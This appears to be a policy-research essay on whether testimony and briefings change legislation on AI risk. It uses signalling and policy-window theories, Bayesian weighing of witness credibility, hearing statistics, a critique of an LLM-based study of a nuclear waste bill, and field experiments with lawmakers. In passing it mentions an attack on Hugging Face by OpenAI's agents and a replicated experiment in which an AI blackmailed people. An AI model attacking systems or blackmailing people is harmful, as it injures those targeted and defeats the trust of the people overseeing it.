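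A hearing uses up staff time and a scarce day on the calendar, so a chair who wants to license AI companies has a reason to skip it if the testimony is likely to be weak. A senator who never watches the hearing can therefore learn something from the chair's decision to hold it. If hearings took no time or effort, the chair would hold one regardless of the evidence, and other members would learn nothing from the decision.

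*A signaling theory of congressional oversight* applies similar reasoning to federal agencies. An agency can learn from a hearing how likely the committee is to make the effort to pass a bill overruling it, and may compromise before there is any bill. An AI company could likewise use a hearing to judge how likely legislation is, and tighten its safety rules without waiting for a law.

Holding a hearing is a weaker signal when the chair has other reasons to hold it, such as television coverage. An AI hearing with a famous company head attracts plenty of coverage. A long technical session on how to test models would bring less publicity, so other members could learn more from a chair's decision to hold one.

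### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that timing explains much of what gets onto a government's agenda. In *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, Signé (2026) describes Kingdon's three "streams": problems that people want the government to solve, policy proposals worked out by experts, and politics, including elections and the public mood. The streams mostly develop separately, but a new law becomes possible when they come together for a short period, called a policy window.

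Attention moves on quickly, so somebody usually has to have a solution ready beforehand. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that many policy windows open, but most close before anyone can use them.

Congress in 2026 fits this account fairly well. The Hugging Face attack supplied a problem, and the testing bill that Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced ten months earlier supplied a proposal. The politics were unfavorable, because the president was hostile and the House was about to leave for six weeks. Some later researchers, whom Signé reviews, distinguish an agenda window, when a problem meets a proposal, from a decision window, when party numbers and vetoes settle whether the proposal passes. In those terms, the attack opened the agenda window in July, but the decision window stayed shut.

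Witnesses can act as what Signé calls "problem brokers", who get people to see something as a public problem and leave the solutions to others. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had roughly this effect. But brokers can't choose which part of the problem lawmakers take up. In a 2024 study cited by Signé, Schiff found that public discussion of AI on social media influenced Congress's agenda when it was about economics but not when it was about ethics. Extinction doesn't fit neatly under either heading, but the finding may help explain why warnings about it so often led to questions about jobs.

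Kingdon's framework is easier to apply after a bill has passed or failed than before. Someone can nearly always find a policy window to explain why a law passed, or say that the window closed if it failed. Critics have complained about this flexibility, and Signé describes attempts to use measurable conditions instead, such as how much organised opposition a proposal faces.

### How far a warning should move a lawmaker

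Few lawmakers can check a claim about superintelligence for themselves, but they can ask whether the witness would give the same warning if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, can then be used to calculate how much the warning should change their belief in the claim. The numbers below are hypothetical.

Suppose a lawmaker thinks a claim of catastrophe has a 5 percent chance of being true, and an independent expert would warn 90 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent if it were false. Out of 1,000 such claims, the expert would warn about 45 of the 50 true ones and 190 of the 950 false ones. Only 45 of the 235 warnings would be correct, so after hearing one the lawmaker should raise the probability to about 19 percent.

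| Witness | Chance of warning if the claim is true | Chance of warning if it is false | Lawmaker's belief after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 90% | 20% | About 19% |
| Someone who gains from warning | 95% | 80% | About 6% |
| Someone who warns against their own interest | 60% | 5% | About 39% |

How far a warning moves a lawmaker's belief depends on how many times more likely the witness is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. The witness who gains from warning would do so almost regardless of the facts, so the warning carries little information. The witness who loses by warning often stays quiet even when the danger is real, but is the most convincing of the three when they do speak up.

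A lawmaker can also learn from a witness who doesn't warn. If the independent expert testifies and gives no warning, the lawmaker's belief should drop from 5 percent to below 1 percent. If the witness who would lose by warning gives none, it should drop only to about 2 percent. So if senators in May 2023 thought that talk of extinction would hurt OpenAI's business, Altman's failure to mention it should not have reassured them much.

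The calculation for the expert assumes that the expert was picked without regard to their views. But committee staff often interview witnesses first. Suppose they talk to ten experts whose errors are independent, and invite one who will give a warning. Even if the claim is false, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of the ten would warn. A lawmaker who knows how the staff chose the witness should therefore raise their estimate that the claim is true from 5 percent to only about 6 percent, even though the expert is sincere.

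### Company heads, resigning employees and academics

Academics come closest to being independent experts, though some have industry ties and others have built reputations on alarm or scepticism. Independent experts can also be inaccurate. An honest professor who finds most new technologies frightening would have a false alarm rate well above 20 percent.

An employee who resigns to warn people usually gives up good pay, which suggests that the warning goes against their own interest. But a laboratory with thousands of employees may well have a few who would resign in alarm even if the danger were imaginary. One resignation is therefore weaker evidence than the table suggests, and the departure of a large share of a safety team would be stronger evidence.

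Company heads' motives are harder to judge. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from smaller rivals, and frightening claims may impress investors. The same claims may also lead to lawsuits and strict regulation, and worry customers. Habermas thought that people judge sincerity by comparing words with behaviour, and company heads who call AI dangerous while racing to build it seem insincere by that test. But someone who sincerely fears AI might keep building it because they believe a more careless rival would otherwise build it first.

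People disagree most about the credibility of employees who warn of catastrophic AI risk but stay at their companies. When Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave an extinction estimate, some people took it as a blunder and others as marketing. They disagreed about whether fear raises or lowers an AI company's value, and the credibility of such a warning depends heavily on the answer.

Suppose a lawmaker thinks such an employee is equally likely to gain or lose by warning, and uses the table's figures for each case. After hearing the warning, the lawmaker should put the danger at only about 9 percent, well below the midpoint between 6 and 39 percent. People who gain from warning do it far more often, so the warning itself should make the lawmaker about 91 percent sure that the speaker gains. Even a lawmaker who began 90 percent confident that the employee was making a sacrifice should put the danger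 at only about 21 percent, so a little suspicion about motives makes an insider's warning much less convincing.

A witness's motives matter less when lawmakers can check the claim. Anthropic's Jack Clark had a commercial reason to recommend export controls on chips, but other researchers could repeat the blackmail experiment he described to the House. An estimate that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction is much harder to check.

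### When belief does not decide the vote

All of these inputs are guesses. If the independent expert would raise a false alarm 50 percent of the time instead of 20 percent, the lawmaker's estimate should be about 9 percent instead of 19 percent. A lawmaker who starts at 0.1 percent should reach only about 1 percent even after a warning that goes against the witness's own interest. Two reasonable people can therefore hear the same testimony and still disagree widely about the risk.

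Lawmakers also answer to parties and voters. Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* models a committee that advises a decision-maker, such as the full chamber, on two policies that are equally likely at the outset to be the right one. Advocates always recommend the same policy, while neutral witnesses are right 80 percent of the time. The decision-maker knows which witnesses are advocates and ignores them. Committee members may invite them anyway, because showing off an ally wins political support.

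One neutral witness raises the chance of a correct decision from 50 to 80 percent. A second adds nothing on average, because the two either agree or cancel each other out. A third raises the chance to about 90 percent. Members stop inviting neutral witnesses when the political reward for inviting an advocate exceeds the value of better information, which happens sooner if the members disagree strongly about policy.

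A biased lawmaker can believe a warning and still vote against acting on it. Suppose a senator values correctly leaving AI alone more than four times as much as correctly regulating it. After a neutral witness warns of danger, the senator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that regulation is the right policy. The senator still votes against it, because a 20 percent chance of the larger benefit is worth more than an 80 percent chance of the smaller one. Milder bias can instead give the minority party a reason to invite a neutral witness who might change the outcome. Park's experiment supported the model, but the participants were students, who do not have to answer to voters as lawmakers do.

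The stakes can also have the opposite effect. A lawmaker who puts the chance of extinction at 6 percent may decide that this is already far too high and vote for a strict law.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Researchers can compare a bill's text before and after a hearing. *From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) tries this on a nuclear waste bill and sets out what each theory implies. If committees hold hearings to gather information, recognised experts should mostly influence technical provisions, through specific numbers and procedures. If members use hearings to take positions, testimony should mostly show up in findings and other statements without legal force. If they use them to deliberate, several witnesses should shape how the bill frames the problem and its solution.

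California's SB 53 is mixed evidence for Mayhew's account of position-taking. As Mayhew might have expected, the legislature mentioned loss of control in the findings but left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. But it also required large developers to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Position-taking explains this requirement poorly, because few voters will hear of it.

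Members' behaviour in private would also be useful evidence, because a member who wants only to display a position has little reason to sit through a private briefing and ask technical questions. What retiring members say is useful too, since they have no election to win. Senator Thom Tillis was retiring when he rejected President Trump's description of AI danger as a "hoax". His statement is hard to explain as an appeal to voters, though he may have had other audiences in mind.

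Researchers could test the signalling model by checking whether senators outside the committee change their votes more after hearings that require a sacrifice from the chair than after hearings that bring easy publicity. Kingdon's account implies that the same warning from the same witness should achieve more when a bill is ready and the politics are favourable. If lawmakers judge witnesses by their motives, they should react differently to the same claim from an employee who holds shares in an AI company and from one who has given them up. If members of each party react the same way to both employees, they are probably following their party and not the witness.

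## Statistical studies and surveys of testimony and legislation

Political scientists have good data on who testifies before Congress but much poorer data on whether testimony changes laws. The most ambitious attempt to trace testimony into a bill is flawed because the committee had approved the bill's text three months before the witnesses spoke.

### Who testifies

In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You sorted the witnesses in their records of congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 into 18 types by affiliation. They matched names against lists of lobbying clients, donors' employers and federal agencies, then cleaned up the results by hand. The table combines their types into broader groups.

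| Affiliation | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| Companies, trade associations and farm groups | 17.0% |
| State and local government, including schools | 11.6% |
| Congress and its support agencies | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Labour unions | 2.3% |
| Others, including private citizens | 8.9% |

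Historically, about one witness in twelve came from a university or think tank, and about one in six came from business. Companies have had a larger role in AI hearings. Leach labeled 38 percent of witnesses only as technology industry, which is more than twice the historical share for business. The comparison is rough because Leach's list has only 21 names. A committee that wants to understand a new product will also naturally call the people who make it.

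Congress also invites fewer witnesses than it used to. The number of House witnesses peaked at 29,665 in the Congress of 1977 and 1978. By the end of the period, Congress was hearing about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s, although the records for the last two years are incomplete. Ban and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including a cut in the number of subcommittees in 1995, the shift of power from committee chairs to party leaders, and the time members now spend raising money.

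### Experts before the bill, interest groups after it

Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings on possible legislation that had no bill attached, adjusting for the committee, the subject and the Congress. They found that committees turn to agency officials and researchers before there is a bill. Hearings on a bill had more witnesses, from a wider mix of organisations, and larger shares of them came from unions, trade associations and membership groups.

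They attribute the difference to whether the chair has put forward a bill. Before doing so, a chair has no public position to defend and is freer to learn something inconvenient. Afterward, the committee has to build a case for the bill and find out which groups will support or fight it. If this is right, the informational and position-taking theories may both describe the same committee at different times.

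Corporations also had a larger share of the witnesses when there was no bill. Committees' search for analysis does not fully explain this, because Ban and colleagues found the most analytical language among agency officials and researchers. Committees may want to hear from firms they are thinking of regulating.

The measure of analytical language is also fairly crude. The researchers counted words associated with reasoning and with requests for information in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016. In testimony of average length (about 1,900 words), an agency official used about 32 more of these words than a private citizen did. The two groups talk differently, but the count doesn't measure whether their claims are correct. An AI company head who confidently makes a false forecast in technical language would score as well as one whose forecast is sound.

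The Senate's AI hearings of May and July 2023 resemble the early, exploratory kind, with senators asking company heads and academics what a law should contain. Ban and colleagues tested their explanation only on House hearings about legislation, so applying it to Senate oversight hearings is an extrapolation. Still, it offers an ordinary reason why so many researchers got to warn Congress about AI in 2023. The subject was new, and the chair had room to explore it whether or not he found the warnings convincing.

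### Divided government and the loss of in-house experts

Party control affects the choice of witnesses too. When the House majority and the president belong to different parties, the share of witnesses from federal agencies falls by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from universities and think tanks rises by two points, from an average of 9.3 percent. Ban and colleagues think majorities look elsewhere for expertise because they don't want to give a platform to officials who answer to the other party's president. The drop in agency witnesses appears mainly on subjects the president emphasises in State of the Union addresses.

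From January 2027 a Democratic House will face a Republican president who often talks about AI. The historical pattern suggests that academics will get more invitations to AI hearings and administration officials will get fewer. But an increase of two percentage points is only one extra academic per 50 witnesses, or one every twelve or thirteen hearings if each hearing has four witnesses. A new committee chair's personal interest in AI safety could easily matter more.

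A larger change followed the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had set up in 1972 to advise it on new technologies. The new Republican majority ended the office's funding in 1995. Ban and colleagues compared the two House committees that had relied on the office most (Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology) with the others. In those two, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 percent relative to the other committees, and the decline continued in later Congresses.

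Their explanation is that finding a good expert itself takes expertise. The office's staff had helped committees sort through competing scientific opinions, and the same reform cut the committees' own staff. The evidence is only suggestive because the reform affected just two committees in the study, and control of the House switched parties at the same time. But if the explanation is correct, a committee that knows little about AI may also be bad at choosing whom to ask about it. It would then depend more on companies and advocacy groups that approach its staff to suggest experts.

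These results all concern who testifies. Ban and colleagues cite earlier work by Paul Burstein as evidence that information presented at hearings has affected bills, but their own study doesn't measure whether any witness changed a law.

### Scoring testimony against a bill

Bosley and colleagues looked for witnesses' ideas in the changes to H.R. 3053, the nuclear waste bill they studied, to measure the witnesses' influence on its text. The bill's sponsors wanted to revive a plan to bury the country's nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and to store some of it elsewhere in the meantime.

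The method has three stages:

1. Software compares the bill as introduced with the version the committee reported, meaning the one it sent to the full House. It found 11 differences in the text. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, sorted them into nine changes: six technical, two organisational and one symbolic.
2. The software splits the hearing transcript into speeches, of which there were 112, and the model decides which speeches are relevant to which changes. With nine changes there were 1,008 possible pairs. The model judged 96 of them relevant, all involving technical changes.
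3. The model gives each relevant pair three scores from 0 to 3, for how early the speaker raised the idea, how much the speech added to the discussion, and how closely it matches the change. Multiplying the scores gives an influence weight between 0 and 27.

The three scores are multiplied, so a speech needs to do reasonably well on all of them. A speech that matches the bill perfectly but adds nothing gets a weight of zero, while one that scores 2 on all three gets a weight of 8.

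Bosley and colleagues report 14 pairs of high influence. They define high influence in two ways, as a weight of at least 6 or as a score of at least 2 on all three measures, and treat the definitions as equivalent. The second, which only ten pairs meet, is stricter because the weight is the product of the three scores, and three scores of 2 give a weight of 8.

The model also classified how each speech might have affected the bill. Of the 82 pairs with any match, it labeled 45 (55 percent) as problem framing, meaning that the witness's description of the problem resembled the bill's approach to it. Another 15 involved a proposed type of solution, 15 involved technical details, six involved a broader theory, and one involved the witness's wording.

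Bosley and colleagues took the concentration on technical changes as support for the informational theory. They took the importance of problem framing and the number of speakers who contributed as support for deliberation. They found no support for position-taking, though they stress that one bill is not enough to settle the matter and that human coders still need to check the model's scores.

There are other reasons for doubt. The model found no political changes, such as changes to who gets money or authority, so there was nothing to compare the technical changes with. Half of the 96 relevant pairs matched only tangentially. Problem framing is also weak evidence of deliberation, because Bosley and colleagues expect members engaged in position-taking to frame problems in ways that suit their election message.

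More generally, the method measures only the correspondence between testimony and legislation, so it can't show that a witness influenced a bill. For example, people who work on nuclear waste have worried for decades that temporary storage will become permanent. If a witness mentions this and the bill guards against it, the idea may have come from that older debate in both cases.

### The committee voted before the witnesses spoke

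The bill's history makes this general difficulty a decisive objection. The dates below come from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Nuclear Waste Policy Amendments Act of 2017* (2017), and the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee's transcript of the hearing that Bosley and colleagues analysed, *Examining America's Nuclear Waste Management and Storage* (2018).

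| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 26 | An Energy and Commerce subcommittee holds a hearing on the bill |
| June 15 | The subcommittee approves a draft |
| June 26 | A member formally introduces H.R. 3053 |
| June 28 | The full Energy and Commerce Committee amends the bill and approves it by 49 votes to 4 |
| September 26 | A subcommittee of a different committee, Oversight and Government Reform, holds the hearing in the study |
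| October 19 | Energy and Commerce files its report and the amended bill |

The committee settled its changes in June, 90 days before the hearing that supposedly influenced them. Bosley and colleagues seem to have made this mistake by relying on the report's date, which they also misstate as November 30. They name the hearing's subcommittee correctly once, but elsewhere assign the hearing to the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that had worked on the bill.

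A draft amendment confirms the order of events. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment to H.R. 3053* (2017) is time-stamped 11:58 p.m. on June 27, the night before the vote. It already contains a ban on moving government-owned waste to the first storage site until regulators decide on Yucca Mountain, an exception if that decision is "imminent", a duty to notify Congress, and a clause preserving the government's responsibility for disposal. All the high-influence pairs concern these four provisions, which appear word for word in the reported bill.

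The model gave the maximum weight of 27 to Katie Tubb of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, for proposing the "imminent" exception and a ten-year limit on it. The June draft contained the exception, and the reported bill's version has no ten-year limit. Bosley and colleagues also describe Tubb's testimony as pivotal to the storage ban. But Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who spoke just before her, had told the subcommittee that under the current bill nobody could move fuel to a new site until regulators had decided.

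The study gets other basic facts wrong:

- Five witnesses testified, not eight or 14 as Bosley and colleagues variously report. None came from a federal agency, although the study includes a finding about how federal agencies exerted influence.
- Lyman appears in one table as a congressman from Michigan. Anthony O'Donnell, a utility regulator from Maryland, appears as an official from Nevada.
- Bosley and colleagues report that the committee removed two non-binding statements of opinion about nuclear waste and the Great Lakes. Both are in the reported bill, and the committee recorded that it had added one of them in June.

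The last error affects the test of the theories. Bosley and colleagues counted the symbolic change as evidence against position-taking because no testimony matched it, but a committee that adds a non-binding statement about a popular cause is doing roughly what Mayhew would expect.

The model probably also missed a political change. RadWaste Monitor's *House Panel Passes Bill to Jump-Start Nuclear Waste Storage* reported that the June amendment reversed the draft's policy by allowing the Energy Department to contract for one storage site before the decision on Yucca Mountain. The amendment also authorised at least $50 million a year for this from 2020 to 2022, and the study defines allocating money as a political change.

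The study is therefore an accidental placebo test, because it applied its method to a case where the true effect must be zero. A sound method should find little or no influence there, but this one found 14 cases of high influence, two of them with perfect scores. Lyman and O'Donnell had also testified at the April hearing, so they may have influenced the bill then and repeated their points in September. That can't explain Tubb's perfect score, because Tubb did not testify in April.

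### A witness whom the committee credited

Testimony may still have affected H.R. 3053. The House Energy and Commerce Committee credited a witness whom Bosley and colleagues could not have found with their method, because he testified in the previous Congress.

On October 1, 2015, Kelly Horn, representing a group of Midwestern states, told an Energy and Commerce subcommittee about a problem with federal grants for transporting nuclear waste. The Energy Department interpreted the law as allowing it to pay for training but not for safety work once shipments began, which Horn said would make the grants less effective. The committee cited this testimony in its report and explained that the bill now clarified what the grants could pay for. The new section appears in the draft amendment of June 27, 2017, almost 21 months after Horn spoke.

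This is much better evidence than a similarity score because the committee named the witness, described the flaw he had pointed out and identified the section that fixed it, and his testimony came before the fix. Some caution is still sensible, since a committee writes its report partly to justify its bill, and states could have made the same complaint by letter. The subcommittee also held the 2015 hearing long before H.R. 3053 existed, which fits Ban and colleagues' account of when committees look for information.

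Horn made a narrow contribution by telling members who already wanted to move the nuclear waste that a rule would get in their way. He didn't persuade anyone that the waste was dangerous or that Yucca Mountain was the right place for it. The correction did not become law through this bill. According to ProPublica, the House sent the bill to the Senate in May 2018, and its last major action was referral to a committee there.

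### Asking legislators directly

*Hearing from All Sides* (Moreland-Russell et al., 2015) analysed 2012 telephone interviews with 862 state legislators in the United States. Most said that testimony influenced them. Many said that it made them more aware of an issue or led them to look into it further, but only 6 percent said that it changed their vote. Those who found testimony influential cared most about the witness, especially whether the person was credible and knew the subject.

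The survey is relevant to AI policy because the American laws on catastrophic AI risk come from state legislatures. It suggests that testimony in California or New York would raise awareness far more often than it would change votes. Awareness is only the first stage of policy uptake, but it can later lead a legislator to ask staff for a briefing or a draft bill.

Self-reports can understate or overstate the influence of testimony. Legislators may not want to admit that a stranger's five-minute testimony changed their mind, which would make the 6 percent figure too low. They may also exaggerate how carefully they listen, since few politicians would tell an interviewer that they ignore the public. People are also often wrong about what persuaded them. A legislator who hears a warning at a hearing and later reads an article about it may sincerely credit the article for their vote, even if the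 testimony persuaded them.

The 6 percent figure is the share of legislators who reported this kind of influence, not the chance that a given witness will change a given vote. Most testimony presumably changes no votes, even among legislators who say that it sometimes does. But a witness can affect a law without changing any votes, as Horn affected H.R. 3053 by pointing out a flaw to people who already supported it.

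(Bosley and colleagues list this survey in their references under four other authors and in a different journal, another sign that their paper needed more checking.)

### Applying these methods to AI testimony

Too few laws on catastrophic AI risk have passed to allow a statistical study of what caused them. Dozens of things differed between the bills that passed and those that failed, including the governor, the penalties and the position of the largest companies, so a regression could not isolate the effect of testimony.

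Comparing drafts is more promising because California publishes many dated versions of its bills. Scoring in Bosley and colleagues' study cost at most ten cents per hearing-bill pair, so scoring a thousand pairs would cost about $100. Establishing when the text changed and who was present is harder. A researcher could score a hearing held before an amendment and use a similar hearing held after it as a placebo. If both produced about 14 high-influence pairs, the scores would show only that witnesses and legislators were discussing the same subject. If the earlier hearing produced 40 and the later one 14, the difference would be worth investigating.

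The AI cases in the earlier sections fall short of the standard set by Horn's testimony. Senator Blumenthal's bill on AI and Section 230 fails on timing because he had already criticized Section 230 before the testimony he credited. The draft SAFE AI Act came after Daniel Kokotajlo's testimony, but the idea they share was already circulating. A language model would probably still score that pair highly.

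California's SB 53 comes closest to showing that a warning about catastrophic AI risk changed a law, because its findings cite hearing testimony, but the legislature did not tie any particular duty to that testimony. A committee analysis that named both the witness and the resulting provision, as the House committee did for Horn, would be stronger evidence.

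## Field experiments that gave lawmakers research evidence

Researchers have tested the effect of information by giving it to randomly chosen mayors, state legislators and congressional offices, though not through formal hearings. Random selection balances out party, ambition and other differences between lawmakers. In the two most informative trials, briefings changed about four or five decisions in every hundred, on subjects far less contentious than AI catastrophe.

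### Briefings on veterans' bills

Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, worked as an intern for the Veterans Caucus of a US state legislature and briefed 76 legislators on pending bills (Zelizer 2018, *Legislating while Learning*). He briefed each legislator on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16 on veterans' issues, and the other 12 served as the comparison. Each briefing covered the problem the bill addressed, its cost and how it would change the law. Zelizer then checked whether the legislators cosponsored each bill, meaning they publicly signed on as supporters.

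Legislators cosponsored 8.1 percent of the bills without a briefing and 13.5 percent with one. That is about five extra signatures per hundred briefings, or 16 from the study's 304. The published version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018), reports a relative increase of 60 percent, which sounds more impressive because so few legislators signed without a briefing.

One bill contained a drafting error, and the briefings on the bill were critical of it. The sponsor later fixed the error and asked for support during the floor debate. Even then, 62 percent of the briefed legislators cosponsored the bill, compared with 78 percent of the others, and 76 percent voted for it, compared with 93 percent of the others. This suggests that legislators were listening to the content and weren't just flattered by the attention. The evidence is suggestive at best, because only 21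 legislators had the briefing and Zelizer singled out the bill afterwards.

That bill also skews the average because it received 56 of the study's 115 signatures. Zelizer's figures imply that briefings raised cosponsorship from 3.6 to 9.9 percent on the other 15 bills.

The briefings influenced legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills but had little effect on the rest. Zelizer combined this trial with a second one and found that unbriefed legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague responded nearly 80 percent as strongly as the colleague did.

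In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed bills drawn by lot. Support for those bills rose, and cosponsorship rose most among members outside the sponsor's party. A group discussion is more like a hearing than a private briefing is, so the result gives some reason to hope that hearings can persuade people across party lines. However, members of a bipartisan caucus may be unusually open to persuasion.

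### The same information from an advocate

A year after the first briefings, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer returned to the same legislature to test whether the messenger mattered (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2023). They randomly assigned some legislators to hear from a caucus staffer, some from a citizen advocate and some from neither. The advocate, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, gave the same information as the staffer about the same kind of bills.

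Legislators cosponsored 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer briefed them on, 13.5 percent of those the advocate covered, and 16.3 percent of the bills in the control group. But the staffer's bills happened to include more of the popular ones. With an adjustment for this, the staffer's estimated effect was 4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1), too imprecise to rule out zero, and the advocate's was minus 1.2 points.

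Camp and colleagues interpret this as a sign that nonpartisan staff have more credibility than advocates. They may be right, but the difference between the two messengers is small enough to be due to chance. Three further trials in a northern state tested emails from professional lobbyists that asked roughly 200 legislators at a time to tweet support for education funding. None of the emails had a detectable effect, and in the last trial nobody in either group tweeted. An email is much easier to ignore than a visitor, so these trials are weak evidence about face-to-face lobbying.

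### More research language in Congress

Crowley, Scott and colleagues ran a trial with 96 congressional offices in 2019, reported in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. The trial covered both the offices and the researchers who would advise them. Staff in the treated offices explained what they needed to know about child and family policy, and the programme then matched them with researchers who had that expertise. Control offices received publicly available research materials.

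Over six months, the programme increased the number of offices introducing at least one child or family bill with research language by 23.3 percent. It did not make offices more likely to introduce child and family bills in general, so its effect was on wording. Crowley and colleagues do not make clear whether 23.3 percent is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. About 65 percent of all the offices introduced a bill with research language, so if the two groups were the same size, a relative increase would mean about 14 extra offices per hundred instead of 23. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the treated offices as "more than 20% more likely" to write such bills, which favours the smaller number.

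Counting bills that contain research language is a loose way to measure success. A bill could qualify by citing a rigorous experiment or by calling for another study, so a bill ordering a report on loss of control would count as much as one that used test results to set a safety limit. The trial did not measure whether any bill passed. Staff in the treatment group also placed 7 percent more value on research as a way of understanding issues, but no more value on using it directly to design policy.

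A later trial, reported in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023), took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, a setting closer to an emerging danger. State legislators who were sent fact sheets published 24 percent more social media posts with research language than the comparison group. These posts count only as public statements on the ladder of policy uptake.

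### A policy that mayors adopted

The best evidence that information can change actual policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors they studied at a convention to a 45-minute session on taxpayer reminder letters. The presenter explained that in several randomised trials, such letters got more people to pay their taxes. The other mayors were not invited to this session but could attend the convention's regular ones.

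Interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality used reminder letters by 10.3 percentage points, from 31.7 percent in the control group. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about zero and 21 points.

Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended. For every hundred invitations, about four more municipalities adopted the letters, or about 34 across all 881 invitations, which is a good result for a short talk.

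In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked Brazilian officials to estimate how much an early childhood programme would improve test scores, then showed them a study's result. On average, officials moved about a third of the way from their own estimate to the study's, though about a quarter did not change their estimates. Officials gave more weight to large studies than to small ones.

### Interest without commitment

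Getting officials interested does not always lead them to act. In *What Drives Politicians to Act on Climate?*, Pereira, Perez and colleagues (2026) invited 1,651 local governments in six countries to a webinar on cutting carbon emissions and varied who sent the invitation. Invitations from a climate scientist attracted more interest than those from a fellow politician, except in the United States, where officials responded less positively to the scientist. But the scientist's invitation did not lead more governments to make a climate pledge.

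Local polling did better in the United States. When the invitation included local opinion on climate change, officials were more interested and more willing to make a pledge if local support was higher. This suggests that some politicians need to hear about their voters' views as well as the danger.

In *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, Pereira and Zelizer (2026) randomly assigned 150 local politicians in Germany, Switzerland and Britain to a two-hour course on either evidence or citizens' assemblies. The evidence course raised statistical literacy and willingness to pay for evidence, but political constraints still affected how politicians used it. The researchers registered the trial 18 months after it ended, so the registration doesn't guard against selecting the most favorable outcomes.

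Learning that a policy failed can discourage officials from further testing. Briscese and List found that policymakers who saw disappointing results for a college savings incentive became more realistic about it but wanted fewer experiments.

### Why AI warnings would probably move fewer lawmakers

None of these trials tested a warning about AI catastrophe. Most of the differences between such a warning and the evidence they tested suggest that the warning would have a smaller effect, at least on votes for costly rules.

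The Brazilian mayors learned about a policy that several experiments had already tested. There is no comparable sample of AI catastrophes, and the odds of extinction remain disputed. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* found only basic statistical literacy among 3,500 European mayors and councillors. Many of them would presumably struggle with a 10 percent estimate based on personal judgement. The facts of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents are easier to establish, so a briefing on it would be closer to the information in the trials.

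The effect is also smaller when a policy costs more. Reminder letters are cheap, and Zelizer thought that $200,000 a year was probably enough to defeat one of the veterans' bills. A licensing system or a limit on AI research could cost companies billions, and those companies would send their own experts to the same legislators. In Zelizer's state, none of the 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and nobody was likely to visit a legislator the next day to rebut the briefing.

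The recipients were also fairly willing, since the congressional offices had agreed to meet and the mayors had chosen to attend. The results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen if every lawmaker had to sit through an AI briefing. They are a better guide to the effect of ordinary briefings, which also reach people who agree to meet.

A legislator who becomes worried about AI still needs a majority to act, while a Brazilian mayor can start sending letters without winning a vote. Zelizer's result makes this problem look worse, because most of the extra cosponsors were already inclined to support the sponsor, and some would have voted for the bill anyway. A lack of local relevance may be a further handicap. Earlier research cited in the People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) suggests that local relevance can matter as much to policymakers as rigour, and human extinction is no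 more relevant to one district than to another.

It is unclear how party will affect lawmakers' views on AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that support for AI regulation rose between 2022 and 2023 from 43 to 68 percent among Republican local officials and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats. But early agreement can break down, and the political scientist Daniel Schiff, whose survey and case studies appear in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asks whether AI will become partisan as other issues have. If it does, American legislators may come to treat AI scientists as they treated the climate scientist.

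AI warnings have two advantages over evidence about reminder letters. Many lawmakers know little about the risk of losing control of AI, so they have more to learn than a mayor who has already heard of reminder letters. The stakes are also much higher, so a smaller change of mind could be enough to win a vote. On balance, persuading four or five lawmakers in a hundred looks optimistic for a strict AI bill, though perhaps not for a modest one.

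### A trial of AI risk briefings

Researchers could test this in US states with pending bills on catastrophic AI risk. They would invite legislators to choose a date for a 45-minute session on AI without telling them which of two topics it would cover. One session would cover catastrophic risk, including the Hugging Face attack, laboratory results that other teams have repeated, the range of expert estimates and the best objections to them. The other would cover an unrelated subject, such as how state agencies buy AI software. A nonpartisan legislative office would run both, and legislators in the second group could have the risk briefing after the trial.

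The main outcome would be whether legislators cosponsor two kinds of bill within six months, one requiring companies to publish safety plans and one imposing an expensive requirement, such as a licence. The researchers would register these outcomes in advance. They would also ask legislators to estimate the risk before the session, just after it and a year later, and follow the bills through committee votes and enactment.

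Measuring beliefs and bills together would help locate the obstacle:

- If legislators become more worried but cosponsor neither bill, politics is probably stopping them.
- If they cosponsor only the cheap bill, the likely obstacle is cost.
- If their estimates don't change, the briefing failed to persuade them in the first place.

With a single bill, the trial would need about 1,030 legislators to detect a rise in cosponsorship from 8.1 to 13.5 percent, assuming the usual 5 percent significance threshold and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect. Zelizer could use just 76 legislators because he had 16 bills, but few states have that many bills on catastrophic AI risk. Congress has only 535 voting members, so the trial would have to use state legislatures, which have about 7,400 members in total.

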